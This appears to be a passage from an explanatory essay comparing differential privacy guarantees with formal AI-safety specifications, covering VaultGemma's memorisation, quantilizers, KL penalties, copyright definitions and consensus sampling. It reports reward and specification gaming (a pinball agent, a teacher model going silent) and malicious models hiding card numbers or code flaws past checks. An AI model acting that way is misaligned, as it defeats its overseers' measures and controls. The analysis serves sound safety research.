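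If a secret appears in k sequences, a general rule for groups raises the factor from e^ε to e^(kε) and multiplies δ by

1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε).

For a secret that appears in seven sequences, the factor is about 1.2 million and the allowance is about one in 48,000. With 13 or more sequences, the allowance exceeds 1, so every program satisfies the inequality and the rule no longer limits leakage. These figures are upper limits, so the true leakage may be far smaller.

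Google explains this openly in a shorter article, also called *VaultGemma*, by two of the model's developers (Sinha and McKenna, 2025). They write that the model essentially doesn't know a fact that occurs in just one sequence, but can generally provide a fact that many sequences contain. They add that a guarantee for each user would be better where it is clear which data belong to whom.

To be useful, a language model has to learn repeated facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France. But differential privacy cannot distinguish that kind of fact from a phone number that appears on twenty web pages.

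Two tests of VaultGemma's memorisation show the effect of this choice. Google's developers took about a million samples from the training data, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorised text. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi ran a similar test on passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of about 14,500 passages exactly, and 9.8% when it had five tries at each.

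In one case, VaultGemma received the first half of a hash, a random-looking string of characters, and produced the second half. Such a string is practically impossible to guess, so the model must have learned it. Diwan and colleagues couldn't inspect the training data and don't know how often each passage occurred in it. Their result is still what one would expect given the guarantee, and they say it doesn't violate the guarantee.

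DP may well have helped even with this repeated text. Gemma 2 2B, built by a similar recipe without DP, completed 10.9% of the passages. It is about twice VaultGemma's size, and larger models tend to memorise more, but a Llama model the same size as VaultGemma completed 10.7%.

Google could have chosen a smaller ε or a larger unit, but that would have made VaultGemma worse, and it already performs well below other models of its size. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, VaultGemma answers 11% of questions correctly, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 1B, which was trained without DP. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compares the factual accuracy of the same two models when they write about a topic. VaultGemma averages 43% on AI topics and 40% on science topics, while Gemma 3 averages 52% and 50%. Gemma 3 also benefits from a newer training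 recipe, so DP may not account for the whole difference. Here too, people have to decide how much accuracy to give up to protect a phone number.

### Secrets that belong to several people

*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives an early and thorough account of how hard it is to define which data to protect. In its example, Alice texts Bob that she is getting divorced. Bob asks about custody of the children, and later tells Charlie the news. If the unit of data is everything Alice wrote, two of Bob's messages still contain her secret. Expanding the unit to every conversation she took part in still leaves out Bob's chat with Charlie.

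A person's secret can leak even if they contributed no data. Researchers often train models on emails from the energy company Enron. Brown and colleagues found one in which an employee sends a colleague their wife's social security number. Differential privacy limits only the effect of a person's own data, so it doesn't protect the wife, who contributed none.

The household with the contagious disease had a similar problem, but one could argue in that case that statistics are meant to reveal facts about groups. This argument is less convincing for text. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a huge leak of financial documents, for a year before they published anything. Having that many people write about the investigation did not make it less secret, but DP would have protected it much less than a secret that one person wrote down once.

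Brown and colleagues prefer the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity. On this view, information stays private if it travels only in ways that fit the context in which someone shared it. Whether it fits depends on who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and the terms on which they shared it. A counsellor on a crisis line may tell an emergency service, but not a friend, what a caller said. People can keep a secret without forgetting it if they know when not to share it.

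A guarantee for each secret, instead of each record, would come closer to this. Someone would first have to mark where every secret begins and ends in trillions of words, though, and DP is attractive because it avoids that kind of work. Brown and colleagues accept that training a model with DP is better for privacy than training it without, and that models often leak less than the proven limit. But they object to calling the result "privacy-preserving", and conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people meant to be public.

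### Whether public data need protection

Most private models offer less protection than VaultGemma. Developers usually start with a model trained on public web data without DP, then fine-tune it on a sensitive dataset with DP, so the guarantee covers only the sensitive dataset.

This works very well by the usual measures. On ImageNet, a standard test in which a model sorts images into 1,000 categories, private training from scratch reaches about 39% accuracy at ε = 8, while a model pretrained on four billion web images reaches 86.8% at ε = 1 (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, *Position*, 2022). *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) takes a favourable view of this method and reports that language models fine-tuned this way lose only a modest amount of accuracy.

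Tramèr and colleagues doubt that the result deserves to be called private. They imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on its users' chat messages with ε = 0.1. A user called Peter W. types "The phone number of Peter W. is:" and the model completes the sentence correctly. The company replies that it has kept its promise, because the number came from the web pages used for pretraining, which included a report he had sent to the government years before. Peter W. is a real person, though, and GPT-2 can reproduce his number.

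OpenAI's image model CLIP scores 96.2% on CIFAR-10, a simpler image test, without having been trained on any of that test's training images. It therefore has perfect privacy with respect to those images, with ε and δ both zero. Likewise, before any fine-tuning, GPT-2 has perfect privacy with respect to the company's chat messages, even though it can already output Peter W.'s phone number.

Defenders of public pretraining can answer that whoever put the number on the web caused the leak. Tramèr and colleagues compare the model to someone who collects scattered personal details and posts them in one place, which harms people even if every detail was already public. Some of these people never published anything themselves. GPT-2's training data include a transcript of a private group chat about politics, whose members probably didn't know anyone had recorded it.

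Another defence is that companies should explain the guarantee better. This is partly right, since the theorem is true and a company can explain it in one short sentence: "we protect your chat messages, but not what others have put on the web". But a company that just calls the model "privacy-preserving" will mislead Peter W., and Tramèr and colleagues fear that people like him will then also stop trusting DP where it covers all the data, as in a census.

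VaultGemma's developers agree with the critics. They write that applying DP only during fine-tuning can create a false sense of security, so they used it from the start. But they used an existing tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, which was built without DP. Google DeepMind's *VaultGemma* page also advertises the model as a basis for custom models that are "private by design". The page gives the exact guarantee, but a customer has to know what "sequence-level" means to see how much it leaves out.

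### Specifying what a safe system may do

Dalrymple and colleagues rank safety specifications from 0 to 7, by how much safety each kind would bring if it worked:

- Level 0: no specification.
- Level 1: human judges rate the system by intuition.
- Level 2: a specification in ordinary language, which a black-box AI system interprets.
- Level 3: hand-written formal specifications of limited properties that are fairly easy to express.
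- Level 4: a logical formula in which neural networks stand for some human concepts.
- Level 5: a specification that AI puts together from parts, all of which humans have audited.
- Level 6: hand-written formal specifications of comprehensive safety properties, which take a lot of work to express.
- Level 7: a complete encoding of everything that people might want, in every context.

On this scale, DP would be at about Level 3, since it formalises one limited part of privacy. Engineers routinely formalise limited parts of safety too, such as the requirement that a robot must not collide with anything, or that a controller must keep a machine within a certain range. They can also specify what a whole system must do without defining correct behaviour for each of its parts. Nobody can formally define what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly in a camera image, but "the car doesn't hit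 anyone" is much easier to express.

Safety gets harder to define as systems become more general. Dalrymple and colleagues take the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, so a specification based on outcomes needs a very detailed world model. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but a verifier would then need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. With either specification, people will disagree about borderline cases of harm.

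The GSAI paper refers to formal definitions of harm by Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, who is also a co-author of the GSAI paper. Roughly, an act harms someone if it causes an outcome below a default, which is a level of well-being the person could normally expect, and a different act would have led to a better outcome. Without the default, an act would harm someone whenever a different act would have left them better off, so anyone who kept £100 would harm every stranger they could have given it to. With the default, keeping the money does strangers no harm, because they don't normally expect to be given £100.

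The difficulty is choosing the default. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the right dose of a painkiller, and it answers correctly but doesn't mention that the drug is dangerous with alcohol. The person has a few drinks and falls ill, as they would have if they had read the dose on the packet. The chatbot did them no harm if the default is how they would have fared without it, but it did if the default is how people fare after talking to a competent pharmacist. The definition gives a clear answer once someone picks a default, but picking one requires deciding what a chatbot owes its users, which is most of the original question.

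### Learning the specification from people

Developers could try to learn what people want through reward learning, in which an algorithm observes people's choices and looks for a reward function, a numerical score for outcomes, that would explain them. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that most kinds of data, even in infinite amounts, fit many different reward functions.

Suppose that a driver at the crossing would have a one in 1,000 risk of hitting someone by driving on, and could remove that risk by waiting three seconds. If drivers always wait, they must count hitting someone as at least as bad as 3,000 seconds of delay, since 3,000 × 1/1,000 = 3, but we can't tell how much worse. A penalty of 4,000 seconds fits the data as well as one of four million, and watching more drivers in the same situation won't show which is right.

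But the two penalties lead to different behaviour in other situations. If the risk is one in 100,000, the expected cost of driving on is 0.04 seconds with the smaller penalty and 40 seconds with the larger one. A car that has learned the smaller penalty will drive on, while one that has learned the larger penalty will wait. A verifier could prove that either car obeys its specification.

Data from riskier and safer crossings would narrow the range, but only if the algorithm interprets them correctly. Some drivers fail to stop because they are looking at their phones. An algorithm built on the assumption that drivers are paying attention will infer that these drivers don't mind the risk. Dalrymple and colleagues note that many methods are very sensitive to such assumptions, and that people usually can't read the learned reward function to check it.

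Another option is a conservative specification, which rules out everything dangerous along with much that isn't. For example, developers could require that an AI system have no incentive to influence the outside world. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests specifying which states a system must stay out of, and dealing separately with how well it does its job. This avoids having to write down everything people value. This approach is easiest where engineers know which states are dangerous, such as an overloaded power line. For a chatbot, a simple conservative rule would be to give no medical advice at all, but this would also withhold the warning about alcohol.

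### How the two gaps differ

In the everyday sense of the words, "private" is probably about as hard to define as "safe". A system that respected contextual integrity would need a model of the social world that included who Alice's friends are and what Bob may tell them. Defining harm requires a similar model. DP does not, because it concerns only a program and its data.

Some GSAI properties can be stated mostly in terms of the machine, without predicting how people will fare. Dalrymple and colleagues mention computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in a certain place. But these properties protect only against particular dangers. For an AI system that gives advice, writes software and runs a business, nobody has found a property that is as easy to state as DP and covers what people mean by safety as well as DP covers what they mean by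 privacy.

The guaranteed system may also widen the gap. Suppose a company measures harmful medical advice by counting users who report side effects within a week. That may work well enough for advice from ordinary doctors. But if an AI system searches for the most popular advice that keeps the count low, it may recommend drugs that make people feel better at once but damage the liver over ten years. This is Goodhart's law again, but here users could be harmed even if all of the world model's predictions were correct.

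The Laplace mechanism, by contrast, only adds a random number to a count. It doesn't search for outputs that satisfy the definition but still embarrass a patient. Attackers do search for ways to exploit the output, but the theorem already covers anything they might do with it.

Training a language model with DP is a less clear case. The training process searches for a model that predicts text well within the privacy limit, and learning repeated text helps with that, even when the text contains somebody's phone number. A better learner may well pick up more of this text, although the limit for each sequence still holds. People can also exploit the gap between the formal limit and what it is meant to protect, by choosing a small unit of privacy so that they can advertise a small ε.

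Dalrymple and colleagues partly answer Goodhart's law by requiring that it be possible to satisfy a safety specification completely. Once a system has done so, it gains nothing by pushing the measure further, unlike a system that tries to maximise a score. But the system usually has another goal, such as giving popular advice or making fast deliveries, and will look for the plan that best serves that goal among all those that meet the specification. If the specification wrongly permits a dangerous shortcut, that plan may well use it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a specification may have to be very accurate to remain reliable for a system that is good at planning.

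Finally, an outsider can identify what a guarantee leaves out more easily for privacy than for safety. Someone who knows a privacy guarantee's unit, ε, δ and which data it covers can work out its limits. It doesn't cover anything that would have happened without that unit of data, or anything that depends on many units. Diwan and colleagues had no access to VaultGemma's training data, but they could tell from the published guarantee that they should try repeated text. Peter W. would need help to do the same, though any expert could give it to him.

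An outsider can read the car's rulebook too. But to find a missing rule, they have to think of a situation in which obeying all the written rules leads to something bad, and no formula lists such situations. If the specification contains neural networks, as at Level 4, even the written rules may be hard to interpret.

### What proponents say in reply

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most approaches to AI safety need a formal specification, or at least a formal statement of what the AI system should optimise. A developer who trains a model to score well with human judges has also chosen a measure of good behaviour, and Goodhart's law applies to that measure as much as to a formal specification. Ammann adds that many people can criticise an explicit specification. She contrasts this with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles, where it is not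 entirely clear how the principles affect the model's behaviour.

Like a world model, a specification can be written down and still be wrong. People may rely more on a mathematical guarantee than on a model that has only done well in tests. The company that answered Peter W., for example, was confident because it had a proof.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also expects AI to help write specifications. AI systems could suggest specifications, criticise them, and look for cases in which two candidates disagree. For the car's two reward functions, such a system could search thousands of crossings, find one where the risk is one in 100,000, and ask people whether the car should wait. Their answer would help the developers choose between the two functions, which ordinary crossings could not do because both functions agree on them.

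This method finds only flaws on which the candidates differ. If both rulebooks forbid hitting pedestrians but neither covers blocking an ambulance, both allow the car to stop in front of one. Ammann also suggests that AI should look for surprising consequences of a single specification, which could catch this flaw if the AI recognises which consequences people would object to. The AI doesn't need a formal definition of harm to do this, because it only has to propose cases for people to judge. But people can judge only the cases they see, and an AI that is better at planning than the one looking for flaws may find others.

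## Can the form of the privacy guarantee be borrowed for AI safety?

A hospital that uses differential privacy doesn't have to list the disclosures that would hurt a patient, because the guarantee is an inequality that holds for every possible set of outputs. If a similar inequality held for an AI system, nobody would need to write down everything that counts as harm. Researchers have tried to apply this form of guarantee to goal-seeking agents, copyright, and groups of language models that check each other.

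### Bounding a risk that nobody has defined

Take two systems that face the same question. A reference system gives each possible output y with probability p(y), and a new system gives it with probability q(y). Suppose that the new system is never more than R times as likely as the reference to give any particular output:

q(y) ≤ R · p(y) for every y.

Now let U be any set of outputs. Adding up the inequality over U gives

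q(U) = Σ_{y∈U} q(y) ≤ R · Σ_{y∈U} p(y) = R · p(U).

If U is the set of harmful outputs, the new system's risk of producing one is at most R times the reference's. The proof works for any U, so people who disagree about what is harmful can each apply it to their own list. If R is 50 and the reference produces an output on someone's list with probability one in a million, the new system does so with probability at most 50 in a million.

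The bound also applies to the consequences of an output. Suppose output y leads to an accident with unknown probability a(y). The new system's accident risk is Σ q(y)a(y), which is at most R · Σ p(y)a(y), or R times the reference's accident risk. This bound requires no world model, as long as both systems would be used in the same situation. DP works the same way, with e^ε in place of R and a neighbouring dataset as the reference.

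A differential privacy proof can use any neighbouring dataset as its reference, but for an AI system, someone has to find a reference that is already safe enough and also useful, which is difficult. A system that always refuses to answer is safe, but it gives every other output a probability of zero. If the new system's probabilities are capped at a multiple of the reference's, it would have to refuse every time too.

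### Choosing among the things people do

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed using ordinary human behaviour as the reference. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces her idea with an AI system whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. If the system always picks the action with the highest expected utility, it may well find a profitable way to cause one.

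Taylor's alternative, a quantilizer, starts with a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps those that make up the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks among them at random in their original proportions. Each action it keeps becomes at most 1/q times as likely as before, and the probability of the rest drops to zero, so the ratio R is 1/q. If a quantilizer picks from the top 10%, its expected harm is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, however much harm each action does, provided the harm is never negative.

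Suppose a trader is equally likely to try any of 1,000 plans. One of them would crash the market, and an AI system's utility function, which counts only profit, ranks it first. A maximiser always chooses this plan. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the 100 top-ranked plans, so it chooses the crash 1% of the time. With q = 0.01, its expected profit is higher, but it chooses the crash 10% of the time. According to MIRI, Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same limit on expected harm scores higher on the utility function.

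A quantilizer reduces the risk that an optimiser will exploit mistakes in its world model, because it can raise the probability of a misjudged plan only by a fixed factor. But that factor multiplies the risk in the base distribution. If ordinary traders cause a crash once in a thousand attempts, even a cautious quantilizer based on their behaviour is unacceptable. MIRI also notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

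*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee can fail when the utility function leaves out benefits as well as costs. If half of what a trader does has a large hidden benefit and the other half has an equally large hidden cost, the trader does no harm on average. But a quantilizer might keep only the harmful half, because the utility function doesn't distinguish between the two. The limit on costs would still hold, but the benefits that offset them would be gone.

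Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple video games and simulations, giving each system a flawed measure of success. In a pinball game, an agent that maximised its score learned to trap the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely. Quantilizers achieved what the designer wanted better than the maximisers did in all three tests, but they did somewhat worse than plain imitation of human players in two. One of those two was pinball, the only test to which Taylor's guarantee applied. The programs had only samples of human play and could only approximate a true quantilizer, so there was an implementation gap here too.

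### When the reference is an imitation

Chatbot developers already use something similar. They train a base model to predict human text, then use reinforcement learning to make it score well on some measure of good answers. To stop it from drifting into strange behaviour, they penalise it for moving too far from the base model.

The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(q(y)/p(y)) over the new system's own outputs. Limiting an average is weaker than limiting every output, but the penalty still becomes infinite if the system ever does something that has zero probability under the reference. A limit on the difference between probabilities would be much worse, as it was for privacy. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that under such a limit, a reward-maximising system makes only the highest-reward actions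 more likely. When the reward is flawed, these may be the actions that people fear, even if the reference is perfectly trustworthy.

Cohen and colleagues' main argument is that a KL penalty can fail because the base model only imitates the people developers trust. Suppose an engineer would never delete her company's backups. Her past behaviour doesn't prove this, so an imitator trained on it gives deletion a probability of, say, one in a thousand. A system that deletes the backups one time in a hundred is within a factor of 10 of the imitator, but it isn't within any factor of the engineer, because her probability of deleting them is zero.

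More training data might seem to solve this, since a better imitator should be more certain. Cohen and colleagues prove that it helps extremely little, at least for an ideal imitator that considers every theory of the engineer that a computer program can express. This imitator prefers simple theories, and each extra bit in a program halves its starting weight. The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Take any theory that predicts the engineer well.
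2. Add a twist: after some event that has never happened before, she will do whatever earns the AI system the most reward.
3. If the twist makes the program Δ bits longer, the new theory starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original.
4. Both theories make the same predictions until the event happens, so no amount of data from before it can separate them.

With a 20-bit twist, the imitator must assign the second theory at least a millionth of the probability it assigns the first. A system can therefore wait for the event and then maximise its reward while keeping its total KL divergence from the imitator to at most about 20 bits. As data accumulates, some of the simple events that had not yet happened will occur, but others will remain. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining one grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.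 They compare this to self-driving cars, whose developers keep meeting new road conditions despite their enormous datasets.

No real model covers every possible theory, so they also ran an experiment. The language model Mixtral played both a teacher and a student in conversation. The teacher earned a reward when a separate program classified the student's replies as positive in tone. The teacher could diverge from the base model by a total of 10 or 20 nats (units like bits, but based on natural logarithms) over each conversation.

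With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the program scored as neutral, so the teacher could receive this modest reward repeatedly. Most of the divergence came at the start, because once both sides were silent, the base model also predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the teacher did this only part of the time. Ten nats correspond to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the system behaved unlike the people being imitated even though it stayed close to the imitator.

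This was a small experiment with a 2023 model, and the result was rude rather than dangerous. It also didn't test whether reward-maximising plans are simple in general, as the theory requires. But it shows a system using a simple pattern that its base model couldn't rule out.

To fix this, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible theory gives it. If the true theory of the engineer is among them, the imitator never overestimates how likely she is to do something, so any limit relative to the imitator also holds relative to her. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability, the system asks a human for help. Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a large model. A few trained models could stand in for the full set of theories, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate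 to rely on this where mistakes could be catastrophic.

### Copyright and near access-freeness

Copyright is the most thorough test so far of the form of the DP guarantee outside privacy. To win a case in the United States, a copyright holder has to show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. Two poets who independently write the same poem therefore don't infringe each other's rights.

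Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, turned this into a definition called near access-freeness (NAF). For each copyrighted work C, the reference is a "safe" model trained without access to C. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every C, every prompt x and every output y,

p(y | x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(y | x).

This is the ratio argument with R = 2^k. The model's chance of producing something like C is at most 2^k times the chance that a model without access to C would do so by accident. If the chance of an accident is 10^−30, as it might be for a long passage, and k = 10, the bound is about 10^−27.

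NAF resembles DP but is a weaker requirement. DP limits how much one record can change the whole trained model, while NAF limits only what the model outputs. A model that stored its entire training set would violate DP but could satisfy NAF if it never output the stored text. Vyas and colleagues think this suits copyright, which protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself. Leaking a few bits can reveal a diagnosis but is unlikely to reproduce a copyrighted work.

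NAF also doesn't require noise. Vyas and colleagues split the training data in two, keep each copyrighted work in only one half, and train a model on each half, so for any given work, one of the models was trained without it. For each possible output, they take the lower of the two models' probabilities, then scale the results to add up to 1. The combined model gives any output at most 1/Z(x) times the probability that the model trained without the work gives it. Z(x) is the total before scaling, and it measures how much the two models agree on prompt x.

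Aloni Cohen (not the Cohen who studied imitators) proves in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2026) that this method can produce a model that recites its training data. Suppose the training program also builds a lookup table that lists each work under a description of its ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. Someone asks for rhyming advice about getting through life, and the data include Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* The model trained on the half of the data containing the book gives it a probability of 1 and every other text a probability of 0. The other model gives the book a tiny probability. The lower of the two probabilities is therefore 0 for every text except the book, and scaling these values up raises the book's probability to 1.

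The theorem still holds. The two models hardly agree on this prompt, so 1/Z(x) is so large that the bound allows any probability up to 1. Requiring the same small k for every prompt would prevent this failure, but Aloni Cohen proves that a user could still reconstruct the training data a little at a time over many prompts.

Aloni Cohen calls a training method tainted if the same user can copy a work from any dataset with a probability above 99%, given only that work's unprotected ideas. The user can't be to blame for the copying, because nobody could know the text of every work in every possible dataset. A definition of copyright protection should at least rule out tainted methods, but near access-freeness (NAF) doesn't.

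The lookup table is an artificial example, and Aloni Cohen accepts that NAF may be useful in many natural settings. But an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi suggests that the problem can also arise in practice. According to Cohen, they tested image models protected by a variant of the same approach. A picture's original caption, a few words long, produced a copy 0.4% of the time, and specially optimised prompts did so 8.5% of the time. Repeated attempts with these prompts raised the rate to 77%. Their variant departs from the published algorithm in a way that may matter, so this is strong evidence of a weakness but not proof.

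NAF also has a specification gap, because it compares a model with another model, whereas a court compares the output with the original. The legal scholars Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann object that someone who copied a work can't defend themselves by showing that they would have copied it from somewhere else anyway.

### A clean room for users

Aloni Cohen's replacement is named after an engineering practice. A company that wants to build a compatible version of a rival's product gives a team the specifications but never shows them the product, so any similarity must be the team's own work.

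The new definition covers everything a user does, including asking many questions, combining the answers and drawing on what they already know. For each copyrighted work, it uses a hypothetical "clean room" in which the same user has a model trained on the same data minus that work and anything derived from it. The user is β-blameless if, in each clean room, the probability that they produce something substantially similar to a work missing from the data is at most β. A training method is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user of the real model copies with probability at most κ.

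Aloni Cohen proves that DP training meets this definition if the dataset is "golden", which means that at most one item in it derives from any given copyrighted work. It could contain the cover of the Beatles' *Abbey Road* or one parody of it, but not both. Removing a work and its derivatives then removes at most one item, so the real dataset and the clean-room dataset are neighbours. DP keeps the probability of copying that work below e^ε times its clean-room value, plus δ. Adding this up over all N copyrighted works that the dataset draws on gives

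κ = (e^ε · N + 1) · β + N · δ.

DP succeeds where NAF failed because it limits how much a work can affect the trained model as a whole. The limit therefore also applies to anything a user makes with the model, however many prompts they use.

But the guarantee requires a very small β. With ε = 5, 200,000 works and δ = 0, the formula multiplies β by about 30 million. Someone who will accept a 10% risk of copying in a wedding toast needs a β of about three in a billion. (Cohen's own figure is about one in a million, which seems to leave out the factor e^5.) A novelist who will accept only a one-in-a-billion risk needs a β of about 3 × 10^−17. Cohen guesses that a careful user could achieve a β between one in a million and one in a billion, which just about covers the toast but not the novel. Summing over all works is very pessimistic, though, since most of them are unrelated to what the user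 is writing.

Golden data are also hard to obtain. Aloni Cohen thinks experts could check tens of thousands of items, enough to fine-tune a model, but calls checking hopeless for the vast datasets used in pretraining. Repeated passages in VaultGemma's training data caused the same problem for privacy. Nobody, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless. Cohen thinks people can be blameless mainly because they routinely avoid copying. The proof therefore assumes that the data are golden and the user is blameless, and DP can't establish either.

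### Sampling where several models agree

Quantilizers and NAF both require someone to identify a safe reference. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) assumes only that enough models in a group are safe, and no one needs to know which ones.

The concern is harm that nobody can detect by looking at a model's output. A malicious model could hide a security flaw in a long program, or a stolen credit card number in an ordinary-looking picture. Cryptographers have proved that some of these hidden messages are undetectable in practice from the output alone. But the model that hid the message gives that exact picture a much higher probability than honest models do, and a program can compare the probabilities.

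The algorithm takes k models, an assumed number s of safe ones and a limit R on the number of rounds. Each round works like this:

1. Choose one of the k models at random and have it produce an output y.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to y.
3. Accept y with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.
4. If y is rejected, start again. After R rejections, give no answer.

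The chance of producing y in step 1 is the average of all k probabilities. Multiplying this by the acceptance probability gives the chance that a given round returns y, which equals the average of the s lowest probabilities. That chance is at most the average over the s safe models, because no group of s probabilities has a lower average than the s lowest. Over R rounds, the chance of returning y is at most R times as large. The ratio argument then applies, with the average of the safe models as the reference. If the safe models' mean risk is ε, the algorithm's risk is at most εR.

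Suppose three of five models are safe, with a mean risk of one in a million, and R is 100. The risk for each prompt is then at most one in 10,000, even if the other two models coordinate to cause harm.

Suppose the two bad models each give a probability of 1/2 to a program with a hidden flaw, and the safe ones each give it one in a million. Picking a model at random and using its answer would produce the flawed program 20% of the time. Under consensus sampling, the program also appears in 20% of rounds, but the algorithm accepts it only about five out of every million times it appears. Each round therefore returns it with a probability of one in a million, and the probability of returning it within 100 rounds is at most one in 10,000.

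Kalai and colleagues also prove a limit on how much information the bad models can pass on through the algorithm's answers. The algorithm gives the same results as one in which the safe models write R drafts and the bad models only choose which draft to release, if any. With R = 100, the bad models have 101 choices, so each answer carries less than seven bits of information from them. Someone who fears that an AI system could manipulate people through its answers might want this kind of limit.

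The drawback is that the algorithm may abstain from answering. How often it abstains depends on the safe models' overlap, which is the sum, over all outputs, of the lowest probability that any safe model gives each output. In the five-model case, the algorithm abstains at most about once in 38,000 prompts if the overlap is 0.3, but may abstain 90% of the time if the overlap is 0.003. A higher R reduces abstention but loosens the safety bound, and Kalai and colleagues prove that no method achieves a better trade-off.

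Overlap between models is high for yes-or-no questions and perhaps for chemical formulas. For long text it can shrink exponentially with length, because two honest models rarely word an essay the same way. The same problem made 1/Z(x) so large for copyright. When overlap is small, consensus sampling abstains, while the copyright method scales up whatever overlap there is.

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on images. Two sources generated ordinary pictures with the model Janus-Pro, and a third used the same model but hid a fictitious 20-digit card number in each picture. A decoder recovered the number from all 150 of the third source's pictures. Choosing a source at random would have leaked a number a third of the time, but consensus sampling never leaked one in 30 prompts. It abstained on 37% of prompts with R = 1 and on none with R = 4.

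The test was easy because the honest sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and because the dishonest one assigned its own picture a probability of 1, which made it stand out as much as possible. With so few prompts, the results are consistent with a leak rate of up to 12%. Kalai and colleagues describe the experiment as a sanity check. It supports the theorem's mechanism but doesn't show that the method would work for different models writing long answers.

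A follow-up by researchers in China, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), removes abstention. If all R rounds fail, its algorithm picks one of the rejected outputs. It reports better safety and usefulness than the original in tests, but its bound has an extra term:

risk ≤ R · μ + (1 − Z)^R · ρ.

Here μ is the safe models' mean risk, Z is the chance that a round accepts an output, and ρ is the chance that the fallback answer is unsafe. The paper treats the extra term as negligible for large R, which is reasonable when the models overlap a lot. But with Z = 0.001 and R = 100, the term is about 0.9ρ. The guarantee is then little better than the fallback's own protection, and the fallback is used precisely when the models disagree.

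### The price of a safe reference

None of these methods can make a safe system out of unsafe parts. Kalai and colleagues say that if every model gives an unsafe answer to a prompt, their algorithm will too. They expect it to help more against backdoors than against jailbreaks, because an attacker would have to plant a backdoor in several models, while some jailbreak prompts already work on many models. Developers who train on similar data with similar methods may give their models the same faults.

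The theorem needs no definition of harm, but someone who wants to know the actual risk still has to estimate the risk of the reference. To conclude that the five-model system fails at most once in 10,000 prompts, they need evidence that three of the models fail only once in a million. They can't get this evidence by counting failures if nobody can recognise a flawed program by looking at it.

An honest model that knows nothing about a 67-bit secret (the size of the hidden card numbers) has a 2^−67 chance of producing it by accident, whatever else is wrong with the model. The argument for NAF relies on the same reasoning, since a model that has never seen a long poem is very unlikely to write it. But an honest model can easily give bad medical advice by mistake, so the risk of that is an empirical question.

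Some harms also appear only across many outputs. Suppose a bank's reference system rejects 10% of loan applicants, and a new system rejects 10% of men but 20% of equally qualified women. No decision is more than twice as likely as under the reference, and each rejection might look reasonable on its own. The harm is the difference in rejection rates, which a list of unacceptable letters to applicants can't capture. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their sets of unsafe outputs can't describe such disparities, or harm that builds up over several interactions.

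Proponents of GSAI are also interested in relative guarantees. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 thesis for the ARIA programme she now directs, lists an upper limit on the probability of harm "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual" among the specifications the programme hopes to verify. For an AI system that controls part of an electricity grid, this would mean comparing the risk of a blackout when the system acts with the risk when it does nothing.

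The ratio argument can't provide such a limit. Doing nothing is a reference with only one output, so the ratio is infinite for any system that ever does anything else. The verifier has to compare outcomes instead of outputs, which requires a model of how the grid responds to the system's commands and how it behaves without them. Doing nothing may also be a poor standard. If a grid would fail within minutes without control, almost any controller is safer than none, and the limit would permit a great deal of harm.

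## Do the guarantees survive repeated use and combination?

A hospital usually publishes more than one number, and a car makes thousands of decisions on every journey. To build a large system from guaranteed parts, engineers need to know how much of each guarantee remains when the parts are used repeatedly and other people and machines act on their outputs. For differential privacy, they can work this out from two short theorems, on post-processing and composition.

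### Using a private output

Suppose a hospital publishes a noisy count of patients with a certain diagnosis. A newspaper rounds it, an insurer feeds it into a pricing model, and an attacker compares it with the electoral roll. As long as they have no further access to the patients' records, nothing they do can weaken the hospital's privacy guarantee.

The proof takes a few lines. Let M be an (ε, δ)-differentially private mechanism, and let f be whatever someone does to its output. For any set S of final results, let T be the set of outputs that f turns into a result in S. Then f(M(x)) is in S exactly when M(x) is in T, so

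Pr[f(M(x)) ∈ S] = Pr[M(x) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ T] + δ = e^ε · Pr[f(M(x′)) ∈ S] + δ.

If f makes random choices of its own, the inequality holds for each way they might turn out, and therefore on average too.

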